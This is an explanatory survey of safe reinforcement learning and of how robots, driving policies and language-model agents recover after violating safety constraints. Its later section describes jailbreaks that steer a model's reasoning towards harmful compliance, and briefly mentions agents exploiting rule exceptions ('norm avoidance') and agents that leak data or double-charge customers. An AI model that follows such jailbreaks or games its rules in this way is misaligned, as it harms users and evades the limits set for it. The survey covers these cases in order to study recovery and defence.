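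For example, suppose the robot on a line has a backup policy that steers it towards x = 1 and keeps it between 0.5 and 1.5 once it is there. The robot is at x = 0.3, each step lasts one second, and the predicted next position may be off by up to 0.05 in either direction. If the task policy proposes a velocity of −0.2, the next position will be between 0.05 and 0.15. The shield accepts this proposal because those positions are safe and the backup policy can bring the robot into its range from any of them. A velocity of −0.28 would put the next position between −0.03 and 0.07. The shield rejects it because the robot might end up below zero.

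The proof adds up the permitted risks. If the agent starts in the invariant set, then

probability of staying safe for the whole run ≥ 1 − (ε₀ + ε₁ + … + ε_T).

With a risk of 0.0001 per step, the bound is about 0.9 for a run of 1,000 steps. Increasing N does not change the bound. It requires more computation, but it gives the backup policy more time to return, so the shield can permit more actions. The proof also requires the Gaussian processes' error estimates to be correct. Early in training they were not always correct, and some violations occurred.

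Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method on ten simulated tasks with five runs each. By the end of training, it had no violations on any task. By their count, it earned the highest reward on seven tasks among the methods that were always safe. Two rival filters were equally safe but, unlike this method, had access to the exact dynamics.

The hardest task used a one-legged hopping robot with 11 state variables. The shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. The robot earned the full 1,000 points for staying upright and apparently none for hopping forwards. The researchers acknowledge that the method depends on a good backup policy and a large enough invariant set, which remain difficult to find for complex robots.

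After a violation, no proposal can pass the test, because the simulated path begins outside the safe set. The backup policy therefore takes over, which may well help. If wind pushes the robot on the line to x = −0.5, the backup policy brings it back because, unlike a policy that minimises a flat risk estimate, it steers towards a fixed target, x = 1. But a controller designed to balance a nearly upright pole may not be able to lift one that has fallen over. The theorem covers neither case. Every starting state in the method's problem statement is inside the safe set, so the tests did not begin after a violation.

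### Rules that depend on history

In *RECREG*, the same two researchers extended the approach to rules about sequences of events by adding a monitor's state to the agent's own state. In one test, the agent played *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers. The rule was to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. A single screen does not show how long the diver has been on board, so the monitor counts the steps.

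The shield calculates the risk of a proposed action as if the backup policy took over immediately afterwards. In *Recovery RL*, the risk instead includes that of the task policy's possible later actions. An action can then look dangerous only because the task policy is likely to take further risks, even if an immediate takeover would make it safe. According to *RECREG*, this causes unnecessary interventions.

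The risk limits for individual steps must add up to no more than a total budget, which prevents small risks from accumulating beyond it. If each step onto the corridor's ice carries a 2% risk, an agent with a total budget of 5% may step onto it twice, and the shield blocks the third attempt.

*RECREG* also argues that relabelling is not a full solution. Early in training, the shield may let a dangerous but well-rewarded action through, and the task policy may then keep proposing it. The training rule therefore gives every rejected action a value of zero, the lowest possible value when rewards cannot be negative. In the corridor, the task policy would learn not to propose "left" in cell 1, instead of learning that the proposal is harmless.

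There are three versions, which differ in what the designer knows:

- If the designer knows all the transition probabilities, the safety guarantee holds from the first step.
- If not, the agent can estimate them by counting what happens. The guarantee then requires it to have tried every action in every state many times, which presumably includes the dangerous ones.
- The third version learns the risk directly, and its guarantee concerns the policy that training eventually converges to.

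The first version earned more reward than *ProbShield*, another shield that assumes known probabilities, on each of four small problems, for example 26.3 against 19.0 in a grid world with bombs. Its safety rate was above the required level on three of the problems. On the fourth it was 95.1% instead of the required 96%, a difference within the margin of error. A version with neural networks earned more reward in *Seaquest* than two other safety methods built on the same learning algorithm, and its violation rate was low.

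These tests measured how often the agent broke a rule and how much reward it earned. None of them started after a violation, where the method would have helped little. If the submarine has not surfaced by step 30, surfacing at step 31 is still better than staying underwater with limited oxygen. But the monitor records the violation permanently, so the backup policy receives the same penalty either way. A designer could restart the step count after each violation, which would at least give the agent a new deadline.

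### Learning recovery from people

A robot that learns to recover by trial and error has to experiment close to failure, where a mistake can break something. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, avoid this by having an operator demonstrate recovery, steering the robot by remote control from positions close to failure back to safer ones. They recorded 150 such demonstrations for each of two simulated tasks and 200 for a physical one, and trained the recovery policy to imitate the operator while keeping the predicted risk low.

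Shithil and Liu also changed the rule for switching between the two policies. A risk estimate can be low simply because the network has seen too few similar situations, which might explain failures like those of the physical robot in *Recovery RL*. Their network therefore also outputs an uncertainty score, which measures how little evidence supports the risk estimate. The recovery policy takes over if either the risk or the uncertainty is too high, and the task policy regains control once its proposed actions pass both tests.

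In the simulated tasks, a robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack or place a nut on a peg. In the physical task, it had to plug in a USB connector without entering forbidden areas or pressing too hard. Each method had three training sessions of three hours on the physical robot. The table gives the average number of unsafe events during training.

| | Block | Nut | USB connector |
|---|---|---|---|
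| No recovery policy | 270 | 450 | 56 |
| Recovery policy, ordinary risk estimate | 220 | 358 | 35 |
| Recovery policy, new network, risk only | 234 | 360 | 32 |
| Recovery policy, risk or uncertainty | 154 | 310 | 15 |

All three versions with a recovery policy used the same one, so the table shows the policy's effect separately from the effect of switching. On the physical robot, adding the recovery policy with an ordinary risk estimate reduced unsafe events from 56 to 35, and better switching reduced them to 15. Nearly all of the second reduction came from the uncertainty test, since the new network did no better than the ordinary estimate when it used risk alone. The full method also plugged in the connector in 83% of attempts, compared with 71% without a recovery policy.

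The switch still misses many dangers in unfamiliar conditions. In tests with distracting objects and rearranged cables, it detected 57% of unsafe runs, up from 51% with the ordinary estimate. False alarms improved more, falling from 35% of safe runs to 9%. Early in training, control also sometimes passed back and forth between the two policies near the point of failure.

Shithil and Liu use the same risk formula as *Recovery RL*, so in violating states their risk estimate is also the same for every action. They also label every step after a failure as unsafe, which would include any steps after the robot had freed itself. But their recovery policy also learns by imitation, so if an operator demonstrated how to get out of a forbidden area, the policy could copy the movement without guidance from the risk estimate. The recorded demonstrations begin near failure, however, and Shithil and Liu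 do not report any that begin after a failure.

Two extra tests on the physical robot come closest to re-entry. In one, the robot had to free itself after touching something it should not have, and in the other, it had to get out of a stuck position. With the uncertainty check, the robot completed the task in 82% and 83% of attempts, compared with 64% in both tests when the switch used risk alone. The number of unsafe events fell by about half.

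It is unclear whether these tests began after a violation. In the USB task, a violation means entering a forbidden area or using excessive force, and a robot can touch something gently or get stuck without doing either. The results compare two switching rules with the same recovery behaviour and do not show how often the robot got free or how long it took.

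## Teaching one policy what to do in violating states

In *Recovery RL*, the recovery policy stays in control for as long as a violation lasts, but every action in cell 0 scores the same under its objective. This suggests that the agent lacks a goal rather than a second policy. The usual constrained objective is to earn reward without violating the constraint, which is no help once a violation has occurred or become unavoidable. Some researchers therefore train a single policy with two goals, and the state determines which one applies.

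### One goal inside the feasible set and another outside it

Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call their version RESPO. Each state has a cost c(s), which is zero in the safe set and grows with the size of the violation outside it. For a policy that starts in state s, R(s) is the discounted total reward and C(s) is the discounted total cost:

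C(s) = c(s₀) + γc(s₁) + γ²c(s₂) + …

If nothing happens by chance, φ(s) is 0 when s is feasible and 1 when it is not. The objective is then to

maximise the average of (1 − φ(s))·R(s) − φ(s)·C(s) over the starting states,

subject to C(s) = 0 for every feasible starting state.

Costs are never negative, so C(s) = 0 means the agent never violates the constraint. From a feasible state, the policy therefore maximises reward while staying feasible, and from any other state it ignores reward and minimises the accumulated cost.

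Suppose cell 0 of the corridor has a cost of 1 and γ = 0.9. An agent that moves right at once and then stays in cell 1 has a total cost of 1. The total is 1.9 if it waits one step first, about 5.3 if it alternates between cells 0 and 1 forever, and 10 if it never leaves cell 0. Unlike a flat risk estimate, this objective favours leaving quickly and staying out afterwards.

Ganai and colleagues prove that the best policy under this objective re-enters the feasible set in finite time whenever some policy can, and does so with the lowest possible accumulated cost. They assume that the environment is deterministic, the agent acts forever and γ is close enough to 1.

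The condition on γ matters when the agent must pass through a worse state to get out of violation. Suppose each step in the current state has a cost of 1, and the only exit leads through a state with a cost of 5. The total discounted cost is 1/(1 − γ) for staying forever and 1 + 5γ for leaving. With γ = 0.5, these totals are 2 and 3.5, so the best policy never leaves. With γ = 0.9, they are 10 and 5.5, so the best policy leaves. With these costs, leaving has the lower total whenever γ is above 0.8.

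When chance plays a role, φ(s) becomes the probability that even the safest policy will violate the constraint from s. If that probability is 2%, the reward has a weight of 0.98 and the accumulated cost a weight of 0.02. Nobody knows φ in advance, so the algorithm trains a network p to estimate it, using the target

p(s) = max(1 if s violates the constraint and 0 otherwise, γ·p(s′)),

where s′ is the next state. In a violating state the target is 1, so reward has no influence there.

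The network has to learn more slowly than the policy. Otherwise it measures how often the current, half-trained policy fails, and classifies states that a better policy could handle as infeasible. If it learns too slowly, the penalty for violations in feasible states can become so large that the agent hardly pursues the reward. In Ganai and colleagues' tests, agents became overcautious when the network learned too fast and when it learned too slowly.

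They also prove that training converges, but only to a locally optimal policy, one that small changes cannot improve. The re-entry guarantee applies to the best policy overall, so a trained agent may still fail to leave violating states.

### Worst moment or accumulated cost

RESPO builds on the method of Yu and colleagues. Both stop optimising the reward outside the feasible set, but the earlier method then minimises the worst violation on the path, while RESPO minimises the accumulated cost. The table compares three ways out of a forbidden region for an agent that starts at depth 3.

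| Depth at each step | Worst moment | Sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| 3, 3, 3, 0 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 3, 5, 0 | 5 | 8 | 34 |

The first path is clearly better than the second. The violation at the worst moment is 3 on both paths, but the sum is lower on the first. Ganai and colleagues add that the worst-moment measure gives a weak training signal, because the agent gets no credit for an improvement that leaves the maximum unchanged. The measure also allows any number of further violations, as long as none exceeds the maximum.

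The third path shows a weakness of the sum, under which a brief trip to depth 5 scores better than two more steps at depth 3. That is the wrong choice if depth 5 destroys the robot. Yu and colleagues argue that real safety problems are mostly about the worst case, and they are right about this kind of damage. A designer who wants the agent to leave quickly without going deep can make the cost grow faster than the depth. Squaring the depth, for example, ranks the three paths in the order shown.

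Ganai and colleagues tested RESPO on six simulated tasks, including driving to a goal, flying a drone in a circle and running. On the running task with a two-legged "half-cheetah", RESPO earned the highest reward of all the safety methods and had no violations. On a task of pressing buttons while avoiding moving obstacles, Yu and colleagues' method earned slightly more reward than RESPO but had over three times as many violations.

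In a more direct comparison, the researchers kept RESPO's estimate of φ but replaced the accumulated cost with the cost at the worst moment, and total costs became very high. When they kept the accumulated cost but dropped the split objective and required zero cost everywhere, violations were rare but the reward was close to zero. The accumulated cost and the split objective therefore both seem necessary. However, these totals do not show whether the agent entered forbidden states less often or left them sooner.

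A test with two drones comes closer to showing re-entry. The drones had to fly through a narrow tunnel without hitting the walls or coming within 0.5 metres of each other. A lower-priority rule required them to stay within 0.8 metres of each other so that they could communicate. With RESPO, one drone waited while the other went through. They broke the communication rule in the middle of the flight and satisfied it again at the end. The other methods shown hit the wall. This was a planned return from a harmless violation in a single scenario, but the policy did handle a constraint that it could not satisfy throughout the flight.

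The worst-moment measure remains common. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) surveys methods based on it. The survey describes combining these methods with barrier and Lyapunov functions as an open challenge, partly because those functions can help a system return to safety after a violation.

### A recent method that learns from recorded data

*Offline* reinforcement learning trains a policy on recorded data, without letting it act during training. This could suit recovery, because the recordings can include violations that nobody wants to repeat. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) present an offline method called FOCAL in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*. FOCAL also has a split objective, training the policy to increase reward in states it estimates to be feasible and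 to reduce the estimated violation in the others. In both cases it keeps the policy's actions close to the recorded ones.

FOCAL uses the worst-moment measure. It gives every safe state a value of h = −1 and every violating state h = 25, however serious the violation. (This h has the opposite sign to a barrier function.) The training target for the danger of action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ)·h(s) + γ·max(h(s), V(s′)),

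where V(s′) is the estimated danger of the next state. If s already violates the constraint, h(s) is 25. V(s′) cannot properly be higher than that, so the target is 25 for every action. Once again, the agent in cell 0 has no reason to prefer "right". It can still learn to leave by imitation if the recorded agents did so. In states that are still safe but infeasible, the formula does distinguish between actions, and favours those that postpone the violation.

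Keswani and colleagues tested FOCAL on 26 simulated tasks, with three training runs per task. FOCAL stayed within the cost limit on all of them. Only one of the seven alternatives also did so: FISOR, an earlier method that uses the same danger measure. The table gives average scores for these two methods, where the cost limit is 1.

| | FOCAL reward | FOCAL cost | FISOR reward | FISOR cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
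| Safety-Gymnasium (9 tasks) | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym (8 tasks) | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| MetaDrive (9 tasks) | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

FOCAL earned more reward than FISOR on the first two groups, but on the driving tasks in MetaDrive it had nearly three times FISOR's cost for about the same reward. FOCAL was also faster, needing 1.4 seconds for 1,000 steps of a walking task, compared with about 18 for FISOR. An agent counts as "within the limit" if its average cost per episode is at most 10 in the first group or 5 in the others, so it can pass while violating the constraint in every episode. An agent can therefore score well with the flat danger measure, and a good score is weak evidence of how it behaves after a violation.

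### Starting in the forbidden region

A good objective for violating states has no effect if training never reaches them. RESPO's formula averages over starting states, so if all of them are feasible, φ is 0 for each and the second goal drops out of the formula. In practice, the algorithm applies that goal in every state the agent visits, but as the agent gets better at avoiding violations, it visits fewer violating states and gets less practice at leaving them. Starting some episodes in violating states solves this problem.

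Robots that learn to get up after a fall are a clear example. If the constraint is to stay upright, a robot lying on the floor violates it. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* explains why getting up is harder to learn than walking. Walking repeats the same few contacts between feet and ground, whereas a fallen robot may already be touching the floor with many parts of its body and has to discover which contacts to use and in what order. The reward is also sparse, so the robot gets little feedback until it is nearly standing.

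The paper trains in two stages to deal with this. The manufacturer's hand-written routine for the same robot, the Unitree G1, works only when the robot lies on its back on flat ground. In simulation, the learned policies also worked from other positions and on other terrain. *HiFAR* (2025) similarly trains a humanoid in stages to recover from falls on its back, front or side. To speed up learning, it starts episodes in key states and adds intermediate rewards.

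In *ROOF*, a robot lying under a low obstacle can wedge itself in more tightly if it tries to stand up too early, so it first has to make room. Training rewards every small reduction in the overlap between robot and obstacle, without specifying an escape route. This reward guides the robot's movement long before it is free, much as a graded cost does in RESPO. The policy uses only data about the robot's own body, not images of its surroundings. In one physical test, the robot moved clear of a table's edge before standing up, and in another it tipped a rigid equipment case aside and then stood up.

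These results show that robots can learn to return to safe states when training starts in violating states. But all three papers train policies specifically for getting up, so they don't show whether the same policy can also do the robot's normal work.

### Editing a policy that already drives well

Developers often have a policy that performs well almost everywhere, and retraining it to handle rare dangers could spoil what it already does well. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, therefore freeze the original driving policy π and train a correction δ to add to its output:

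edited action = π(s) + gate(s)·δ(s).

The gate is 0 wherever the original policy can stay safe by itself, so the car drives as before. It is 1 where the original policy would eventually cause an accident but a correction can still return the car to a state the original policy can handle. Guan and Li call such states "recoverable".

To find them, the method learns a score G:

- G(s) = 1 if the original policy stays safe from s;
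- G(s) = 0 if s is already unsafe;
- otherwise, G(s) = β·max G(s′), where the maximum is over the available actions and β is between 0 and 1.

With β = 0.9, a state three steps from safety has a score of 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. A faster return gives a higher score, so the correction learns to bring the car back as quickly as possible. As the correction improves, the car can return from more states.

Recovery has to end in a state where the *original* policy is safe, which is stricter than requiring that some policy be safe there. In a small example with a motorway and a slip road, some positions on the slip road were safe under another policy, but the car could not get from them to the region where the original policy was safe. The method does not change the policy in such states.

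In one simulated scenario, the original policy was slowing for a red light when a car from the side moved into its path. The policy braked harder and still collided. The edited policy intervened three times, for 2.1 seconds in total, and mostly sped up to get past the other car. Removing either of the first two interventions caused a collision, while removing the third only reduced the smallest gap between the cars from 53 to 45 centimetres. A fallback that always brakes would probably have failed here.

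Guan and Li then ran 1,708 scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of recorded urban driving. They counted a scenario as unsafe if the car collided or left the drivable area. For comparison, they retrained all of the original policy's parameters with ordinary reinforcement learning.

| | Original | Edited | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originally unsafe scenarios made safe (of 244) | – | 117 | 111 |
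| Originally safe scenarios that stayed safe (of 1,464) | 1,464 | 1,451 | 871 |
| Unsafe scenarios in total | 244 | 140 | 726 |

The edited policy made 48% of the unsafe scenarios safe but made 13 safe ones unsafe, so the total number of unsafe scenarios fell by 43%. In originally safe scenarios, it intervened only 1.2% of the time and changed the average driving scores by less than half a point out of 100. Retraining repaired almost as many scenarios but tripled the total number of unsafe ones. The retrained policy had practised only on scenarios where the original drove unsafely, so mixing in ordinary driving might have preserved more of its skill.

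This is early recovery. Every state that is already unsafe has a score of 0 whatever the car does next, so the score cannot guide the car out of a violation. A score of 0 makes sense for collisions, but for a violation the car can survive, such as driving too close to another car, a designer could apply the third rule for G instead of the second. The score would then favour the fastest way back to a safe state.

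### Norms that apply after another norm is broken

A numerical cost works well when the agent only needs to end the violation, but laws and social rules often require more. Logicians use the term *contrary-to-duty obligation* for a duty that applies only when someone has broken another one. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) gives the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if it is not full, ought to order supplies.

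*Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) finds obligations in the EU's AI law that apply after another rule has been broken. Some of them fall on a different party from the one that broke the rule. For example, if a "notified body", an organisation that assesses AI systems, fails in its duties, the authority responsible for it must act.

Standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, cannot properly express contrary-to-duty obligations, which say what to do once another rule has been broken. It defines an action as obligatory if it happens in every perfect world, but contrary-to-duty obligations apply only in imperfect ones. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) concludes that a logic needs several levels of preference. Following the original rule is best, breaking it but meeting the contrary-to-duty obligation is worse, and violating both is worst.

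A single penalty for non-compliance separates forbidden actions from permitted ones but does not rank the forbidden ones. Suppose a delivery robot ought to wait outside a closed ward and, if it enters anyway, ought to have its warning light on. If every forbidden action carries a penalty of 1, the robot receives the same penalty whether it enters with the light on or off. Raising the penalty does not help. Neufeld (2022) proves in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* that a higher penalty multiplies every policy's total by the same factor, so the policies stay in the same order.

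In Neufeld's system, a theorem prover checks each action against the rules during training, and the agent receives the penalty if the action is forbidden. The problem comes from the logic as well as the penalty. The agent can take only one action at a time, so a duty to wait strictly forbids both ways of entering. This ban overrides the weaker rule about the light, so the prover marks both ways as equally forbidden.

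A fixed penalty can still encourage an agent to leave a forbidden state if it applies again at every step. In the corridor, the penalty adds up to 10 if the agent stays in cell 0 and 1 if it leaves at once. A fixed penalty fails when the agent's duty after a violation is something other than ending it. If a car hits a parked car, it receives one penalty for the collision, and driving off adds no more. A duty to stop and report the damage, like most remediation, therefore needs its own penalty.

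Graded penalties can provide the missing level. The robot's penalty might be 0 for waiting, 1 for entering with the light on and 3 for entering with it off. Neufeld suggests penalties that depend on how much of the rule system an action violates, but leaves open whether an agent can learn from them.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes a system in which this would be fairly easy. The system checks each norm separately and adds up the violations. If the robot's rules include "when inside, have the light on", entering with the light on breaks one norm and entering with it off breaks two. A designer can also weight each norm.

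The system keeps the violation count separate from the reward, because otherwise a large enough reward could outweigh any penalty. In tasks that end, Alcaraz also recommends not discounting future violations, so that distant but unavoidable ones count in full. RESPO needs a discount factor γ close to 1 for a similar reason.

The experiments in these works mostly test abilities other than recovery. Neufeld trained an agent on a small version of the video game *Pac-Man* with a rule against eating ghosts. Training with penalties reduced the average number of ghosts eaten per game from 0.85 to 0.14, and adding a filter that blocked forbidden actions during play reduced it to 0.001. The agent won 68.5% of games without the rule, 86.3% with both the training and the filter, and 46.6% with the filter alone. This is good evidence for combining a filter with training that takes the rules into account,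 but the agent had no duties that applied after it ate a ghost.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas checked a contrary-to-duty obligation in a simulated drone. The drone ought to fly to a checkpoint, but each move has a 30% chance of going in a wrong direction. If it slips north towards a playground, it ought to return to the start and try again. The researchers forced it north and used an algorithm to check whether it had this obligation to return. In their logic, an agent ought to do whatever its best policies guarantee, so the check shows what the reward already favours. It could reveal a badly designed reward before anyone deploys the drone, but it does not train the drone to return.

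Alcaraz tests whether a simulated taxi learns its job while following norms. A separate set of tests examines *norm avoidance*, in which an agent exploits the rules, for example by creating the conditions for an exception. Contrary-to-duty rules could lead to the same behaviour. If switching on the light cancelled the whole penalty for entering the ward, the robot could enter freely, so entering with the light on must still score worse than waiting.

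Whether an agent should be penalized at all may depend on how the violation came about. Neufeld sees no reason to punish someone for speeding to hospital with a dying child, but would give some penalty to an agent whose own earlier choices had left it unable to obey every rule. A penalty that depends only on the current state cannot reflect this distinction, and Neufeld leaves how to draw it to future research.

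## Recovery in language models and software agents

A large language model generates text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. A software agent built on such a model also writes commands that run programs, change files or call outside services. Its state includes the conversation so far, the files it can access and the records those services keep. The usual preventive method is a *guardrail*, a safety filter that checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks any it classifies as unsafe.

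Refusing a harmful request is often the right response because it leaves the world as it was, but refusing is less useful when an agent is halfway through a task. Suppose an agent has to email 200 employees their payslips, and after 40 emails a guardrail detects that the attachments are going to the wrong people. Blocking the next email prevents further harm, but it doesn't correct the 40 emails already sent or get payslips to the other 160 employees.

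### Replacing an unsafe action instead of refusing

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026) built a guardrail that replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. They tested it mainly on a simulated car that drives at constant speed past obstacles. At each step, the agent reads a text description of the car's position and surroundings and chooses how to steer, and the car keeps moving even if the agent refuses to answer.

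During training, a simulator calculates a margin ℓ, the distance from the car to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For other tasks, ℓ can measure something else, such as the money left in a budget. A small language model learns the value of each action a in state s from the target

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ)·ℓ(s′) + γ·min(ℓ(s′), max Q(s′, a′)),

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the next actions a′. When γ is close to 1, Q is roughly the smallest margin on the path ahead, assuming the guardrail chooses every action after a. If the agent's proposed action has a positive Q, the guardrail lets it through. Otherwise, the guardrail picks the action with the highest Q. The same model therefore both detects danger and chooses the way out.

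The table shows how well different controllers drove when they chose every action themselves.

| | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail that knows the exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Guardrail that reads the text description | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another model's safety ratings of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
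| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The text-reading guardrail, which has about a billion parameters, performed nearly as well as the version with perfect information. The general-purpose models had no training for this task, and newer ones might do better.

Pandya and colleagues then used the guardrail to supervise three other language models as they drove. For comparison, they trained a conventional guardrail that predicts whether the *next* action will cause a failure and, if so, stops the simulation. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended runs before the crash, and it did not help the cars reach their goal more often. Adding a separately trained fallback policy hardly helped either, because the guardrail usually detected the danger too late for the fallback to avoid it, as with the car 15 metres from the wall.

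The new guardrail overestimates its own abilities. When its fallback would have failed after a proposed action, it detected this only 56% of the time. It also needs a simulator that reliably shows the consequences of actions, which many software tasks lack. The safety rule it learns is fixed.

In another test, the guardrail could only give advice. A language model played the driver, and when the driver's intended action looked dangerous, the guardrail wrote a sentence telling it what to do. The advice reduced failures from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver that responded only to advice that sounded urgent, failures fell only from 67.8% to 57.1%. The researchers told the guardrail the correct steering direction in advance, so this test measured how well it could persuade the driver.

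In the shopping test, the agent had a $50 budget in a simulated online store and could remove at most five items from the cart before checkout. One cart held seven items worth $469.89. An unguarded model removed some cheap items first and ended $68.98 over budget. With the guardrail, the total at checkout was $40.94. Over eight starting carts, the guardrail succeeded seven times and the small unguarded models four or five times. GPT-4o also succeeded seven times without special training, so the test shows that the method can work in this setting but not that it is necessary.

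These tests measure early recovery, because the guardrail acts before the crash or the purchase. The shopping cart starts far over budget, so that test would measure re-entry if the rule limited the cart's value at every moment. But the researchers counted only the total at checkout.

### Turning back in the middle of a thought

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. A *jailbreak*, a prompt that disguises a harmful request, can steer this reasoning towards compliance, and the model then often gives a harmful answer. As early as 2024, researchers tried to teach models to turn back. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* used prepared examples in which a special token marks the return to a safe state.

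Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, object that prepared examples cover only a few of the ways in which a model can go wrong, and that a model's own mistakes look different and change during training. Their method therefore collects those mistakes as they occur:

1. The model reasons about a training prompt, and a separate guard model labels each token as safe or unsafe in light of the text so far.
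2. If two tokens in a row are unsafe, the program cuts the reasoning off at the first unsafe token and stores this unsafe beginning. It keeps the 256 most recent ones.
3. The model later continues from a stored beginning 16 times.
4. A continuation earns a reward of 1 if it ends in a safe answer to a harmful request, or in a safe answer that does not refuse a harmless one. Otherwise it earns 0. Training makes the better continuations more likely.

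This resembles starting a robot on the floor so that it learns to get up. The starting point has to be difficult but recoverable, because if all 16 continuations fail, none is better than the others and the model learns nothing from them. That is probably one reason cutting the reasoning off early helps.

The researchers trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 3,000 prompts, half of them harmful. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, gave safe answers to 56.0% of the jailbreaks in a set called WildJailbreak before training and 95.1% afterwards. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same reward reached 82.8%, and RECAP, which trains on a fixed set of unsafe beginnings, reached 80.2%. The new method had the best score for all three models on all four sets of jailbreaks. The side effects were small. Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmless requests fell from 98.8% to 96.4%, and its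 score on a mathematics contest rose slightly.

These scores reflect both how well a model avoids unsafe reasoning and how well it recovers from it. A further test isolates recovery by making each model continue from 500 tokens of its own unsafe reasoning. The table gives the percentage of safe outcomes.

| | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Fixed unsafe beginnings | The model's own unsafe beginnings |
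|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 8.4 | 13.0 | 19.8 | 45.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 9.8 | 22.0 | 45.5 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 43.4 | 40.6 | 83.0 |

Every run starts after something has gone wrong, so this is much more direct evidence of recovery than most of the robot experiments provide. Practising on its own mistakes helped each model, although the weakest still failed more than half the time. Recovery was also harder when a jailbreak disguised its harmful intent within apparently harmless reasoning. On these jailbreaks, the two DeepSeek models gave safe answers only 23.5% and 37% of the time.

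One training run takes about 150 hours of computing time on an H100, a processor for AI work. The method also depends on the guard model's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested the guard on 2,935 partial chains of reasoning, treating GPT-4o's judgements as correct. The guard was right in 94% of the cases it flagged, but it missed about 35% of the unsafe cases (904). The model being trained gets no recovery practice on the cases the guard misses.

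If the rule applies only to the final answer, a model that abandons unsafe reasoning partway through has made an early recovery. If the rule also forbids the unsafe reasoning itself, for instance because users can read it, the model has already violated the rule, and turning back is re-entry. In both cases the model has only produced text, whereas an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file needs to do more than correct its reasoning.

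### Choosing how to repair the damage

In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li and colleagues study this later stage, remediation. They first asked people what makes a repair good. Twenty participants with programming skills compared pairs of recovery plans and explained their choices. From 40 such comparisons, the researchers drew up a list of eight qualities:

- how completely the plan deals with the harm;
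- how closely it focuses on the main problem;
- how likely it is to work;
- how quickly someone can carry it out;
- whether it prevents the same problem from recurring;
- whether it avoids new harm;
- how well it informs the people affected;
- whether it respects the user's choices.

A larger group then rated 1,130 pairs of plans on these qualities and chose the better plan in each pair. They generally preferred fast, narrowly targeted repairs to thorough ones. Their priorities also varied with the setting. For example, they gave more weight to respect for the user's choices in mental health support and to speed in traffic routing.

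The researchers used these choices to train a *reward model*, a small language model that scores recovery plans. When an agent has caused harm, a larger language model writes ten possible plans, and the agent carries out the one the reward model scores highest. A second version replaces the reward model with GPT-4.1, which compares the plans using the list of eight qualities.

To test both versions, Li and colleagues created BackBench, a set of 50 tasks on a simulated Linux desktop. Each task starts after the harm has occurred, and the agent has either 15 or 50 steps to deal with it. In one task, the agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a company-wide chat channel instead of the accounting team's private one. It deletes the message, checks who still has access, posts the file in the right channel and tells the people concerned what happened. This limits the damage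 but can't undo the exposure of data that colleagues have already read.

Human judges compared pairs of complete recovery attempts, and the researchers converted their choices into ratings like those in chess. If one system's rating is d points higher than another's, the model behind the ratings predicts that judges will prefer it with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

When the reward model helped choose a plan, the agent's rating was 120 points higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without such help, which corresponds to winning 67% of comparisons. With the list of qualities, the advantage was 75 points, which corresponds to winning 61%. The benefit was largest when the agent had only 15 steps.

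The evidence that choosing between plans helps is fairly good, but the ratings are relative. They do not measure how often an agent repaired the harm, because judges can prefer the better of two failed attempts. People also disagreed a great deal about what makes a good repair. When two people rated the same pair of plans, their agreement beyond chance was only 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers attribute this to real differences in values, but hasty or confused ratings could also explain part of it. Either way, a single reward model will often choose a plan that a particular user would not.

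The method relies on something else to detect the harm first. In practice, an agent may be unable to detect whether its last action had any effect.

### A payment whose reply never arrives

Suppose an agent asks a payment service to charge a customer €50 and gets no reply. The request may never have reached the service, or the service may have charged the customer and the reply was lost. If the agent sends the request again without checking whether the first one succeeded, a *blind retry*, the customer may pay €100.

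*Rollback* restores a saved copy of the agent's memory and files. It can undo a bad edit but not a charge, because the payment service keeps its own records. The restored agent may also have no memory of the payment request and send it again. *Compensation* offsets an earlier action with another one, such as a refund. The second action can fail, and a customer waiting for a refund is without the money until it arrives. *Reconciliation* checks the service's record before the agent acts. If the record shows the charge, the agent continues with its task. If not, it tries the payment again.

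In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured how often agents repeat an action in this way, using LIMBO, a set of six simulated services that includes billing and email. When a service had carried out the action but its reply was lost, the strongest models checked the record and repeated the action in only 0.5% of runs. Weaker models repeated it in 18%.

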